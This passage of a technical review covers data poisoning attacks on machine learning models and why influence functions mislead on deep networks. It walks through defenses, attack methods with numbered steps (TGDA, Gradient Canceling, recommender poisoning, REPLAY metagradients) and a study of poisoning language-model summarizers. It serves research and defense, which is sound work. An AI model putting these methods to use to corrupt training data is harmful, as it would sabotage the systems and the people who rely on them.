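This defense requires a trustworthy feature extractor, which Peri and colleagues had because their networks had first trained on clean data. A victim training from scratch on poisoned data would have to get one from another source. The defense also requires poisoned images to lie among the target's class in feature space, and newer attacks don't place them there. Huang and colleagues found that MetaPoison's images don't collide with the target in feature space. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on a class of 5,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned by gradient matching. The filter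 removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned. Removing 500 at random would have caught about 200.

Augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, is a simpler defense. Most victims already use it because it improves accuracy. It raised ResNet-18's test accuracy from 87% to 95% in the models that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained. It also disrupts poison designed without it, reducing gradient matching's success rate from 100% to 33%. When the attacker applied random crops and flips while designing the poison and differentiated through them, the success rate rose to 91%. By 2020, published attacks accounted for augmentation.

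A victim can also limit what any image contributes to training by clipping large gradients and adding random noise, as in differentially private training, which protects the privacy of individual examples. Geiping and colleagues found that this works against gradient matching, but pushing the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. They clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole, not of each image, so their test doesn't show what full differentially private training would achieve. They also found that an attacker who knows the noise level can recover some of the lost success by adding the same noise while designing the poison.

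Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, also lowers accuracy. It is usually used as a defense against evasion. When Peri and colleagues tested it against convex polytope attacks, it stopped 98.6% of them without removing any data, but accuracy fell from about 94% to 85%.

### Easy and hard targets

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues questioned what an average success rate means. They used gradient matching to try to move each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images into each of the nine other classes, with 1% poison and eight trained victim models per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, but few of the 900 image-class combinations were near it. About 59% succeeded every time, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

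They found that a defender can predict which images are vulnerable without running an attack. The simplest measure is how often clean networks classify an image correctly, averaged over all epochs and many random starts. Images that the networks get right early and consistently are hard to poison. For some classes, the average attack success rate on such images fell to 47%, compared with 94% for images that the networks often got wrong. Shafahi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2018 with airplane images that were classified with low confidence.

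For CIFAR-10, this measure takes 100 training runs and doesn't depend on which wrong label the attacker wants. A second measure needs only the weights of a clean model w. It is the smallest step size η for which

w − η∇A(w)

assigns the attacker's label to the target. This is one step along the gradient that gradient matching imitates, so a target that takes a long step should also be hard to poison. Xu and colleagues report that this distance helps predict which wrong label is easiest to induce for a given image.

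They argue that researchers should judge attacks on the hardest targets, since an attack that works only on easy ones is a limited threat. That standard suits an attacker with a fixed target, such as one particular suitcase that must get past a luggage scanner. An attacker who can choose among many targets will pick an easy one, and more than half of the combinations in this experiment never failed. The attacker in these tests also knew the victim's clean training data, architecture and training method, so the success rates don't apply when the attacker has to guess them.

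## Since 2019: Why influence gradients mislead on deep networks

None of the image attacks of 2018–2020 used the inverse Hessian, although the first test of influence functions on a neural network with every layer trained had gone well. In 2017, Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST digits. After 500,000 steps, training had not reached a minimum, and the loss did not curve upward in every direction. They therefore damped the Hessian by adding λ = 0.01 to each diagonal entry before inverting it. To test the predictions, they removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, trained for another 30,000 steps, and measured the change in loss on one misclassified test image. The measured and predicted changes had a correlation of 0.86.

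Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the same kind of test on larger networks. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images estimated to influence it most. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects, which is 1 if both rank the training images in the same order. Weight decay is the usual penalty on large parameters.

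| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The 2017 result holds up for the small network but not for ResNet50. Weight decay usually helps, but VGG13 and ResNet18 did better without it on CIFAR-10. Each figure depends on a single test image, so small differences mean little. Several problems occur at once in these networks, and they affect an attacker differently.

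### Many minima

Adding just one layer to the one-parameter model from the first section breaks the assumption of a single minimum with an invertible Hessian. Suppose the victim multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, so that the slope is ab. With the poisoned point at x = 1, the best slope is 0.667, so every pair of weights whose product is 0.667 is a minimum. These pairs form a curve along which the loss is constant, so the Hessian there has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse.

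Having more than one minimum does no harm in this example, because all the minima make the same predictions and the attacker can ignore the flat direction. But in a large network, two minima that fit the training data equally well may disagree about a test image. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) lists this among the conceptual problems with the classical formula, because the model then has no unique response to a change in the data.

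Basu and colleagues tested influence estimates on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, using a network with one hidden layer of five units, small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Approximating the inverse Hessian made only a slight difference, so most of the error on this dataset came from the influence formula.

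### Training that stops early

If training stops before a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and then the influence gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the two-weight network starts from small equal weights and stops at a = b = 0.4, where the slope is 0.16. The Hessian's eigenvalues there are −0.37 and 1.01. The test gradient and the mixed derivative both lie along the direction with the negative eigenvalue, so inverting the Hessian reverses the sign of the influence gradient. The formula gives −0.317, so an attacker following it would move the poisoned point to the left. But moving it to the right makes the slope grow more slowly throughout training, so the victim stops at a lower slope with a higher test loss.

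The usual repair is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

G = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ,

where Jᵢ is the derivative of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Cᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. G leaves out the curvature of the network itself. It has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, which is true of the squared error and of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. In the two-weight example, G with a tiny amount of damping gives 0.185, which has the correct sign. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence to choose data for controlling a language model's internal activations, makes both changes for this reason: modern networks typically stop at parameters that are neither optimal nor stationary.

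Early stopping also makes the measurement used to check the estimates unreliable. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, removed influential images one at a time, and trained for two more epochs after each removal. The correlations between the measured changes in loss and the estimates were below 0.15. But two more epochs on the full dataset lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Removing one image in 1.2 million could easily change the loss by less than that, so we can't judge from the low correlations how wrong the estimates were. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility still unclear, and examined the metrics and procedures behind such tests.

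An attack has to work on the victim's actual final model, so an attacker can't set aside the effects of the extra training the way a researcher measuring one example's contribution can. Unrolling avoids this problem by following the victim's training steps, as do the exact metagradients that later extended it to whole training runs.

### Damping

Adding λ to the Hessian's diagonal is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where θ₀ is the current model. The formula then describes a victim trained with this penalty, which keeps its parameters close to θ₀. In a direction with curvature h, damping reduces the response to a fraction h/(h + λ) of its undamped size. With λ = 0.01, that fraction is 99% for a curvature of 1 and 9% for a curvature of 0.001.

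Because damping suppresses some directions more than others, it can reverse the attacker's step. Take a model with two parameters, with a curvature of 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Let the test gradient g be (1, −0.1), and let the poisoned point have a single input value whose mixed derivative M is (1, 0.5). The influence gradient is −1/n times gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹M, and this product depends on λ:

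| Damping λ | gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹M |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4 |
| 0.01 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |

Adding damping with λ = 0.1 makes the attacker move the point the opposite way, because the steep first direction then determines the move instead of the flat second direction.

The damped answer is sometimes correct. Stopping gradient descent after K steps of size η suppresses the response in flat directions about as much as damping of 1/(ηK) does. With a step size of 0.1, λ = 0.1 roughly describes a victim that trains for 100 steps from θ₀, and the positive sign is correct for that victim. An attacker would therefore want to match the damping to the length of the victim's training, but researchers usually choose the damping to make the matrix invertible and the linear solver stable.

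### Points the model already fits

As in logistic regression, training points that a deep classifier fits confidently have little effect on its parameters. A deep network can reach 99.99% confidence on almost all of its training images, including correctly labeled poisoned ones, and the factor that scales their effect is then 0.0001.

The curvature that such points contribute also shrinks to about 0.0001. The influence gradient then becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers, and damping of 0.01 is 100 times larger than the curvature it is meant to correct. Without weight decay, the training loss of a network that fits every label may have no minimum, since larger weights keep lowering it. Weight decay stops the weights from growing and adds curvature in every direction, which probably explains much of its benefit in these experiments.

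Basu and colleagues saw a related pattern in the small MNIST network. With weight decay, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of influence. Part of the drop is expected, because the second group's scores were low and close together, and therefore hard to rank. Even for the most influential images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Koh and Liang had tested only their top 100, so their correlation of 0.86 applies to the points where the formula works best.

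The early attacks mostly started from ambiguous or mislabeled examples, but these are scarce in a clean-label attack on a network that has memorized its training set.

### Random starts and data order

A victim that trains from scratch may reach a different minimum from the one where the attacker computed the gradient, but researchers disagree about how much the starting point matters. Basu and colleagues compared retraining from scratch with continuing from the trained model and found that the two gave similar parameters and correlations.

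In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained a network with two hidden layers on images of clothing, then removed one example and retrained it both ways. The average distance between the two retrained networks' outputs was 2.97, more than seven times the effect of damping. A real victim's retraining would vary more, because their retraining from scratch reused the original random start and, for most of the run, the original order of the data.

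Differences this large are a serious problem for an attacker who relies on one trained network, which is why MetaPoison averaged over 24 surrogates.

### Changes too large for a straight line

The influence function is a first-order estimate, so it is least reliable when the data change a lot. In the original one-parameter model, training on only the two clean points gives a slope of 1. To predict the effect of adding a point, the formula divides the point's gradient at that slope by the summed curvature of the existing data, which is 5. For a poisoned point at x = 1, it predicts a slope of 0.6, close to the actual 0.667. For a point at x = 10.5, it predicts −23.15, but the actual slope is −0.048. The error arises because the formula leaves out the curvature that the new point adds, which is about 110 at x = 10.5.

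In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) studied this error for groups of training points. They trained logistic regression on five datasets, including Enron and the dog and fish photographs, and built 1,700 groups for each dataset, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They tried to make the estimates fail by grouping points that had similar features, similar gradients or a strong influence on the same test point. The estimated effects of removing a group were often far from the actual effects, and usually too small, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

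A special case shows where the underestimate comes from. Suppose the group consists of k identical copies of a point x in a margin-based classifier. Let c = s·xᵀH⁻¹x, where H is the summed Hessian and s is the second derivative of the point's loss with respect to its margin. A better approximation, which updates the Hessian after the removal, gives

effect of removing the copies = (influence estimate) / (1 − kc).

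Adding copies changes the minus sign to a plus, so the influence estimate is too large. If c = 0.01, adding 100 copies has about half the predicted effect. Concentrated poison, which the filter-evading attacks of 2018 relied on, therefore has less effect than the sum of the influence estimates for its copies.

Koh and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which the estimate had the wrong sign or ranked groups badly, so the high correlations depend on some property of real data that the theory doesn't explain. They left neural networks as an open question. Bae and colleagues later found that the linear estimate gets sharply worse in a neural network as the removed group grows.

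Attackers who follow the influence gradient partly avoid this error because they retrain after each short step with the poisoned point already in the data, so the Hessian includes that point's curvature. An attacker who estimates the effect of 500 new images from one clean model does not avoid it.

### An accurate answer to a different question

Bae and colleagues measured the size of each error separately. They started from full retraining without one example and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate. The table shows how far each change moved the network's outputs, for a ResNet-20 trained on digits and a two-layer language model trained on news text:

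| Change | ResNet-20 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the trained model, not from the original random weights | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Add the damping penalty | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Hold the network to its own predictions, not to the labels | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Replace the result with a linear estimate | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solve the linear system approximately | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five figures were zero to three decimal places. For the neural networks, nearly all of the mismatch came from the first three changes, which alter the quantity being estimated, rather than from the last two, which are errors in estimating it.

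After the first three changes, the result is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. For removing an example z, it is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θ₀) − ε ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

with ε = 1/n. Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction on example i has moved from the prediction of the trained model θ₀. It is the loss at the new prediction minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old one. For the squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. For cross-entropy, minimizing it amounts to training on the old model's predicted probabilities in place of the labels. The trained model θ₀ minimizes this objective at ε = 0 even if its own training never finished, so the derivation no longer needs a stationary point of the training loss.

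This function describes how the trained model would change if its loss on z had to increase while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to what they were. The damped influence formula with the Gauss-Newton matrix gives the linear estimate of this change.

For five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with all three kinds of measured effect on test loss (Pearson correlations):

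| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 random examples per network, so the figures in the first two columns are noisy. (The paper's appendix has −0.10 where the first row has −0.55.) Random examples usually have little influence, which may be why these correlations are lower than those Basu and colleagues found for the most influential examples. LeNet's rank correlation with the proximal Bregman response was also only 0.52.

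Bae and colleagues also confirmed the effect of unfinished training by continuing training twice, once with the example and once without it, and taking the difference. Across four datasets, this difference had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with the influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they trained only the copy without the example.

They conclude that influence functions are accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining, and so aren't fragile. They also say this new quantity can replace retraining in many uses, including data poisoning, but they didn't test a poisoning attack. The victim of an attack trains a model to fit the labels, often from a random start, with no constraint to stay close to the predictions of the attacker's model. The new quantity therefore suits a victim that briefly fine-tunes an existing model much better than one that trains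 from scratch.

### Tests on language models

Research on language models has largely adopted this reading. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix and treats its estimates as approximations of the proximal Bregman response. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, interprets a sentence's influence as how the trained model responds when that sentence is given more weight, not as a prediction of retraining without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

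In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed consistently poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian for models that large, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the fact that a model's parameters can change without changing its behavior. A more accurate solver would fix only the approximation errors.

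Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, examined what the top-ranked examples contain. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with controlled splits of the data, and tested three Hessian approximations on grammar and factual knowledge. On average, the examples ranked as influential were relevant to the model's output, but they did not always have the property under study, and the results varied by setting. Such a ranking may help an attacker choose texts to imitate, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular text will have the intended effect.

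### An attacker only needs a useful direction

An attack can still work when its influence estimates predict the effect of retraining poorly. As in gradient matching, a small enough step helps the attack as long as its direction is within 90 degrees of the true gradient of the test loss with respect to the poisoned input. This holds even if the estimated gradient is ten times too large or too small.

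This tolerance suggests a shortcut, which is to replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The influence gradient then becomes −gᵀM up to a constant, nearly the same expression that gradient matching follows. If H has only positive eigenvalues, g is within 90 degrees of H⁻¹g, so the shortcut pushes the parameters in a helpful direction. This guarantee no longer holds once the attacker multiplies by M to get a change in the input. In the two-parameter damping example, gᵀM is 0.95, while the correct product for a fully trained victim is −4.

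Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tried the shortcut in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. A subpopulation attack falls between a targeted and an indiscriminate one. It tries to cause errors on a whole group of similar examples, including ones the attacker has never seen, while leaving the model accurate on everything else. In these experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and loss function but not its training data, and works from a separate sample. The attacker can find groups by training a network on that sample and sorting the examples into 100 clusters by the features the network computes.

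The simplest version then adds members of the chosen group with flipped labels. On a large network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, adding as many poisoned points as the group had members lowered accuracy on the five worst-hit groups by an average of 61.6 percentage points. Accuracy on the other images fell by about 1.3 points.

To see whether gradients could improve on label flips, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a network that classifies faces by gender, trained on 7,000 photographs. They averaged the drop in accuracy over ten groups, again with one poisoned point per group member:

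| Attack | Victim trains only the last layer | Victim trains all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 8.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Identity in place of the Hessian | 15.5 points | 18.2 points |
| Influence gradient | 38.6 points | Too slow to run |

When only the last layer was trained, the shortcut did nearly twice as much damage as label flips, and the full influence gradient more than doubled the shortcut's damage. Including the curvature clearly helped there, although it took 5.4 hours per attack instead of about 40 seconds. When all 134 million parameters were trained, the shortcut did less damage than the label flips it started from.

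Jagielski and colleagues take this as support for the finding that influence functions break down on deep models. But they never ran the influence attack on the fully trained network, so the result is evidence only against the shortcut. Even that evidence is inconclusive, because gradient matching succeeds on deep networks using a similar expression and much more careful optimization. Plain label flips also worked better on the fully trained network than on the frozen one, so its resistance to the gradient attack does not mean it was robust.

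The same paper repeated Koh and Liang's attack on 30 dog pictures at once, using a frozen network and one altered training image. In the five most successful of ten attempts, the attack flipped the predictions for an average of 60% of the pictures when they came from one cluster and 24% when they were chosen at random. Pictures with similar features respond to the same change in the parameters, so an attacker may gain more by choosing suitable targets than by refining the gradient.

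Defending against subpopulation attacks is difficult. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if n data points fall into k separate groups and a learner decides each group's labels from that group alone, then n/k poisoned points can change the model with probability greater than one half. The smallest group has at most n/k members, so the poisoned points can match or outnumber them. In one test on the face data, the TRIM defense removed all of a 48-point drop in one group but increased another group's drop from 24 points to 26.

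### Choosing which users to attack

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, give influence an even less demanding job. A common type of recommender system represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The attacker adds fake users whose ratings push a chosen item into as many real users' recommendations as possible. For each fake user in turn, the attacker

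1. selects a set of real users with a strong influence on the predicted ratings of the chosen item;
2. adjusts the fake ratings, treated as continuous numbers, to raise the item above its competitors in those users' lists;
3. keeps only a limited number of the highest ratings and rounds them to whole numbers.

Fang and colleagues use influence functions only in the first step. They estimate how removing each real rating would change the predictions for the item, then add up the absolute effects for each user.

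In theory the formula shouldn't apply to this model, because its Hessian is singular even with a penalty on large values. Predictions are products of parameters, as in the two-weight network, and rotating all the lists together leaves the training loss unchanged. The rotations don't change any predicted rating either, so ignoring those directions does little harm. Fang and colleagues also define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences. This ignores how users' ratings interact, but the attack only needs a reasonable list of users and still works with a few wrong choices.

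On a dataset of Yelp reviews, adding fake users numbering 0.5% of the real ones got a randomly selected item recommended to 150 times more users. The attack also worked with partial knowledge of the system, and a classifier trained to spot fake users missed a large fraction of them. Giving every user a weight based on influence, instead of selecting a subset, made the attack stronger but slower.

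### Ranking training data to find poison

Defenders who use influence to choose which training examples to inspect can also tolerate inaccurate estimates if the ranking is roughly right. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a small MNIST training set and ranked the images by self-influence, the score that Koh and Liang had used to find mislabeled emails. Inspecting the top 20% found more than 80% of the mislabeled images. The network was the same kind whose influence estimates had shown almost no relation to the results of retraining.

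Randomly mislabeled images are easy to find because other images of the same digit contradict their labels. Concentrated poison is harder to find. If a training set contains 100 copies of a poisoned point, removing one changes little because 99 remain, so each copy gets a low score. By the formula for copies above, if kc is 0.9, the copies' scores add up to only a tenth of the effect of removing them all. A defender who inspects points one at a time in order of influence could miss the group that does the most damage.

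Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, built a defense on influence rankings for language models that summarize documents. The attacker slips altered summaries into the data used for fine-tuning, so that the model produces summaries that are toxic, biased, factually wrong or opposite in sentiment to the source. The defender

1. fine-tunes the model on the suspect data;
2. estimates each training pair's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents, using DataInf, a fast approximation that avoids solving a linear system;
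3. checks the most influential pairs for signs of tampering, such as a negative summary of a positive document;
4. adjusts the model to raise its loss on the flagged pairs, which partly undoes what it learned from them.

Across nine models and six datasets, with 2.5% to 50% of the data poisoned, 85–92% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. The last step restored an average of 85.3% of the models' original behavior with one-sixth to one-quarter of the effort of full retraining.

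The defense assumes that poison needs unusually high influence to work. Thota and Nilizadeh tested this assumption against attackers who knew about the defense and adapted to it, for example by writing poisoned pairs with only moderate influence or spreading them across batches. Recovery fell slightly, to between 78% and 82%. The content checks in the third step may partly explain why the drop was small, since they look for particular kinds of tampering and don't depend on accurate influence scores. If the attacker's goal were unfamiliar, the defender would have to rely more on the ranking.

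The 85–92% figure is also only the share of flagged pairs that were poisoned, so it doesn't show how many poisoned pairs the defense missed. When no trusted documents are available, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest building the validation set from training pairs with low influence. An attacker who has kept the poison's influence low could then get it into the validation set, which the defender uses as the standard for judging the rest of the data.

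## 2022–2026: Lowering the accuracy of deep networks and poisoning language models

An attacker can make a deep network misclassify one photograph by changing the network's behavior only near that photograph. Lowering its accuracy on all test data is harder, because the clean training examples resemble the test data and still train the network to predict correctly. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked one convolutional network with back-gradient optimization and found no significant effect.

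Even the earlier attacks that succeeded did so partly because the training sets were small. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), Yiwei Lu, Gautam Kamath and Yaoliang Yu reran two older attacks on handwritten 1s and 7s. They kept the poison at 3% of the clean data and found that it did less damage as the training set grew. They then built an attack for networks trained on the full datasets.

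### A game with two different goals

The attack is based on a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best response. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim responds by training on it.

The min-max attack on linear models is a zero-sum version of this game, in which both sides share one loss function. This version fails on neural networks. In one test, zero-sum poison raised a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.13% to 99.55%. The 2022 attack keeps the two goals separate, which brings back the original two-level problem. In each round, the attacker

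1. takes a step along the influence gradient, computed at the victim's current parameters;
2. lets the victim take 20 training steps on the clean and poisoned data.

This method, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), still solves a linear system with the Hessian by conjugate gradients. Unlike the early attacks, it doesn't fully retrain the victim before each step, so the parameters aren't at a minimum and the formula's conditions don't hold. The victim still has to train between the attacker's steps. When a three-layer network was held fixed throughout the attack, the resulting poison lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, compared with 1.50 when the network trained between steps.

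TGDA also produces all the poisoned images together. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to turn a clean image and its label into a poisoned image with the same label. The attacker uses the chain rule to pass the influence gradient from the images back to the generator's weights. Each update therefore changes every poisoned image, and poisoning more images doesn't lengthen the attack. The generator first learns to reproduce its input, which keeps the poisoned images close to the clean ones. Skipping this step reduced the three-layer network's accuracy loss from 1.50 points to 0.57.

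The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each attack removed with 3% poison:

| Data and victim | Accuracy without poison | Label flips | Best earlier attack tested | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 (min-max with decoys) | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (back-gradient) | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (back-gradient) | 1.11 |
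| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 (MetaPoison) | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 (MetaPoison) | 5.54 |

On the MNIST convolutional network, TGDA took 75 hours and the back-gradient attack took 2,153, or about 90 days. The 1.11-point drop in accuracy more than doubled the error rate, from 0.87% to 1.98%. MetaPoison was at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues had designed it to flip single predictions.

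Poison designed on the convolutional network transferred well to the other two models. It lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than poison designed for logistic regression did, and that of the three-layer network by 1.47. Poison designed on the two simpler models did little harm to the others. Filtering the training data didn't help much. Deleting the 3% of training points with the highest influence reduced the damage to the convolutional network from 1.11 points to 1.10. Sever, a defense that deletes points whose gradients stand out along the main direction of variation, reduced it to 0.98.

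### Which corrupted models can poisoning produce?

These drops might be small because the attack was weak or because poisoning can't do much more. To find out which, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared poisoning with an attack that overwrites the model's parameters directly. Changing the convolutional network's parameters by half their size lowered its accuracy by 24.78 points, whereas TGDA had changed them by 74% and lowered it by only 1.11. A smaller change to the parameters can therefore do much more damage than TGDA did, though poisoning may not be able to produce that change.

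As in the attacks with decoy parameters, suppose the attacker chooses a target model θ_d in advance. Let G be the average gradient of the clean data at θ_d. The target is reachable with a budget ε, measured against the clean data, if some permitted poison satisfies

G + ε · (average gradient of the poison at θ_d) = 0.

For least squares, an attacker who can choose any input and any label can always satisfy this equation, however small the budget. In the one-parameter model from the first section, the poisoned point (1, −8) produces a slope of exactly −0.5, which a point with the label −1 could not do.

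Logistic regression has a limit. Take the inner product of both sides of the equation with θ_d. A poisoned point with margin m has the gradient −yσ(−m)x, so it contributes −mσ(−m), which never falls below −0.278, its value at m ≈ 1.28. Moving the point further out raises its margin, but the model then fits it so well that it loses its pull. If c is the inner product of G and θ_d, and c is positive, the attacker needs a budget of at least

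τ = c / 0.278 ≈ 3.6c.

The number c is the rate at which the clean loss rises when all the parameters grow by the same factor, so it is large for models that are confidently wrong. If c is negative, any budget above zero is enough. For two-class linear models with no restriction on the inputs, Lu and colleagues prove that a budget of τ is sufficient as well as necessary.

In a small example, the clean data are three points on a line, with positive labels at −1 and 1 and a negative label at 0. Logistic regression with an intercept gives every point a 67% chance of being positive. An attacker wants to raise this to 80%, which wouldn't change any predictions. The threshold τ is 0.66, so the poison must amount to about two-thirds of the clean data. Adding two ordinary positive points at 0 is enough, because four of the five points are then positive, and no other placement could succeed with much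 less poison.

The threshold is less firm for neural networks. It is computed from the last layer alone, and a target that passes the test may still be unreachable. With more than two classes, the proven threshold is lower, by a factor of about 4 for ten classes and 11 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. Lu and colleagues report the two-class value because it predicted their results better. Their figure of 129% for ResNet-18 is therefore a heuristic estimate, and the proven minimum for that target is about 33%.

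### Gradient Canceling

Lu and colleagues build the poison by using gradient descent on the poisoned images to minimize the squared length of the left side of the reachability equation, a method they call Gradient Canceling. The poisoned images start as clean ones and keep their labels. Gradient Canceling extends the KKT attack to any differentiable loss and to thousands of distinct points, and it takes its targets from the parameter-overwriting attack instead of flipped labels.

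The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The second column shows the loss if the attacker could install the target model directly.

| Victim | Target model | Threshold τ | Gradient Canceling, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 100% poison | TGDA, 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 115% | 22.97 | 67.01 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.03 | 248% | 6.10 | 12.05 | 1.50 |
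| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.78 | 98% | 9.55 | 23.80 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 129% | 13.73 | 18.33 | 5.54 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 108% | 13.22 | 20.15 | 4.42 |

With a budget near the threshold τ, the retrained victim lost almost as much accuracy as the target model. In the two ResNets, 3% poison caused more than half of that loss, despite being far below even the proven minimum. The threshold limits which models an attacker can reproduce exactly, but poison below it can still lower accuracy by moving the victim part of the way toward the target model.

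The choice of target also matters. Halving all of a logistic regression's parameters leaves its predictions unchanged but makes it less confident. Using the halved parameters as the target lowered the threshold from 115% to 54% and raised the damage done by 3% poison from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

A serious weakness of these results is that the poisoned images could contain pixel values that no real image has. On MNIST with 3% poison, clipping the pixels to the range of the clean data roughly halved the damage to logistic regression and cut the damage to the convolutional network from 9.55 points to 5.87. The Sever defense lowered the damage to the convolutional network further, to 4.36 points.

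Lu and colleagues also tested Deep Partition Aggregation, a defense with a mathematical guarantee that divides the training data among many models and takes a vote. With 0.8% poison, the undefended convolutional network lost 2.77 points, leaving it at 96.36%. A vote among 1,200 models reduced the loss to 1.66 points. However, each model had so little data that the vote was only 95.53% accurate without any poison, so the defense lowered accuracy more than the 0.8% poison did. With that poison, the defended system was about 93.9% accurate.

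### Differentiating through a whole training run

TGDA uses the influence gradient in settings where the gradient's assumptions fail, and Gradient Canceling avoids the victim's training altogether. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) returned to unrolling in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* and applied it to the entire training run. The result, which they call a metagradient, is the derivative of a trained model's loss with respect to its training data or settings.

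The backward pass works on the same principle as in 2017, and memory is again the obstacle. Storing every intermediate result would take terabytes, even for a small model trained on handwritten digits.

Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores the state of training (the parameters and optimizer values) at only a few steps and recreates the rest by training again from the nearest stored state. For a chosen number k, it

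1. runs the whole training, saving k evenly spaced states;
2. returns to the start of the last segment and runs it again, saving k states within it;
3. keeps subdividing in this way until it holds k consecutive states;
4. differentiates backward through those steps, deletes them, and moves on to the segment before.

For T training steps, this method stores about k·log_k(T) states and needs as much computation as 1 + log_k(T) training runs, plus the backward pass. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that means about 40 stored states and five runs. Ordinary checkpointing would store about 100. The replayed steps must match the originals exactly, so the attacker has to fix the data order, the image augmentation and every other source of randomness.

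Unlike the reversal method of Maclaurin and colleagues, REPLAY works with any step-by-step optimizer and doesn't have to undo rounding errors. Engstrom and colleagues used it on models with up to 2 billion parameters. Differentiating a training step still takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and the attacker must compute a new metagradient for every update to the poison.

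### Exact gradients can still be useless

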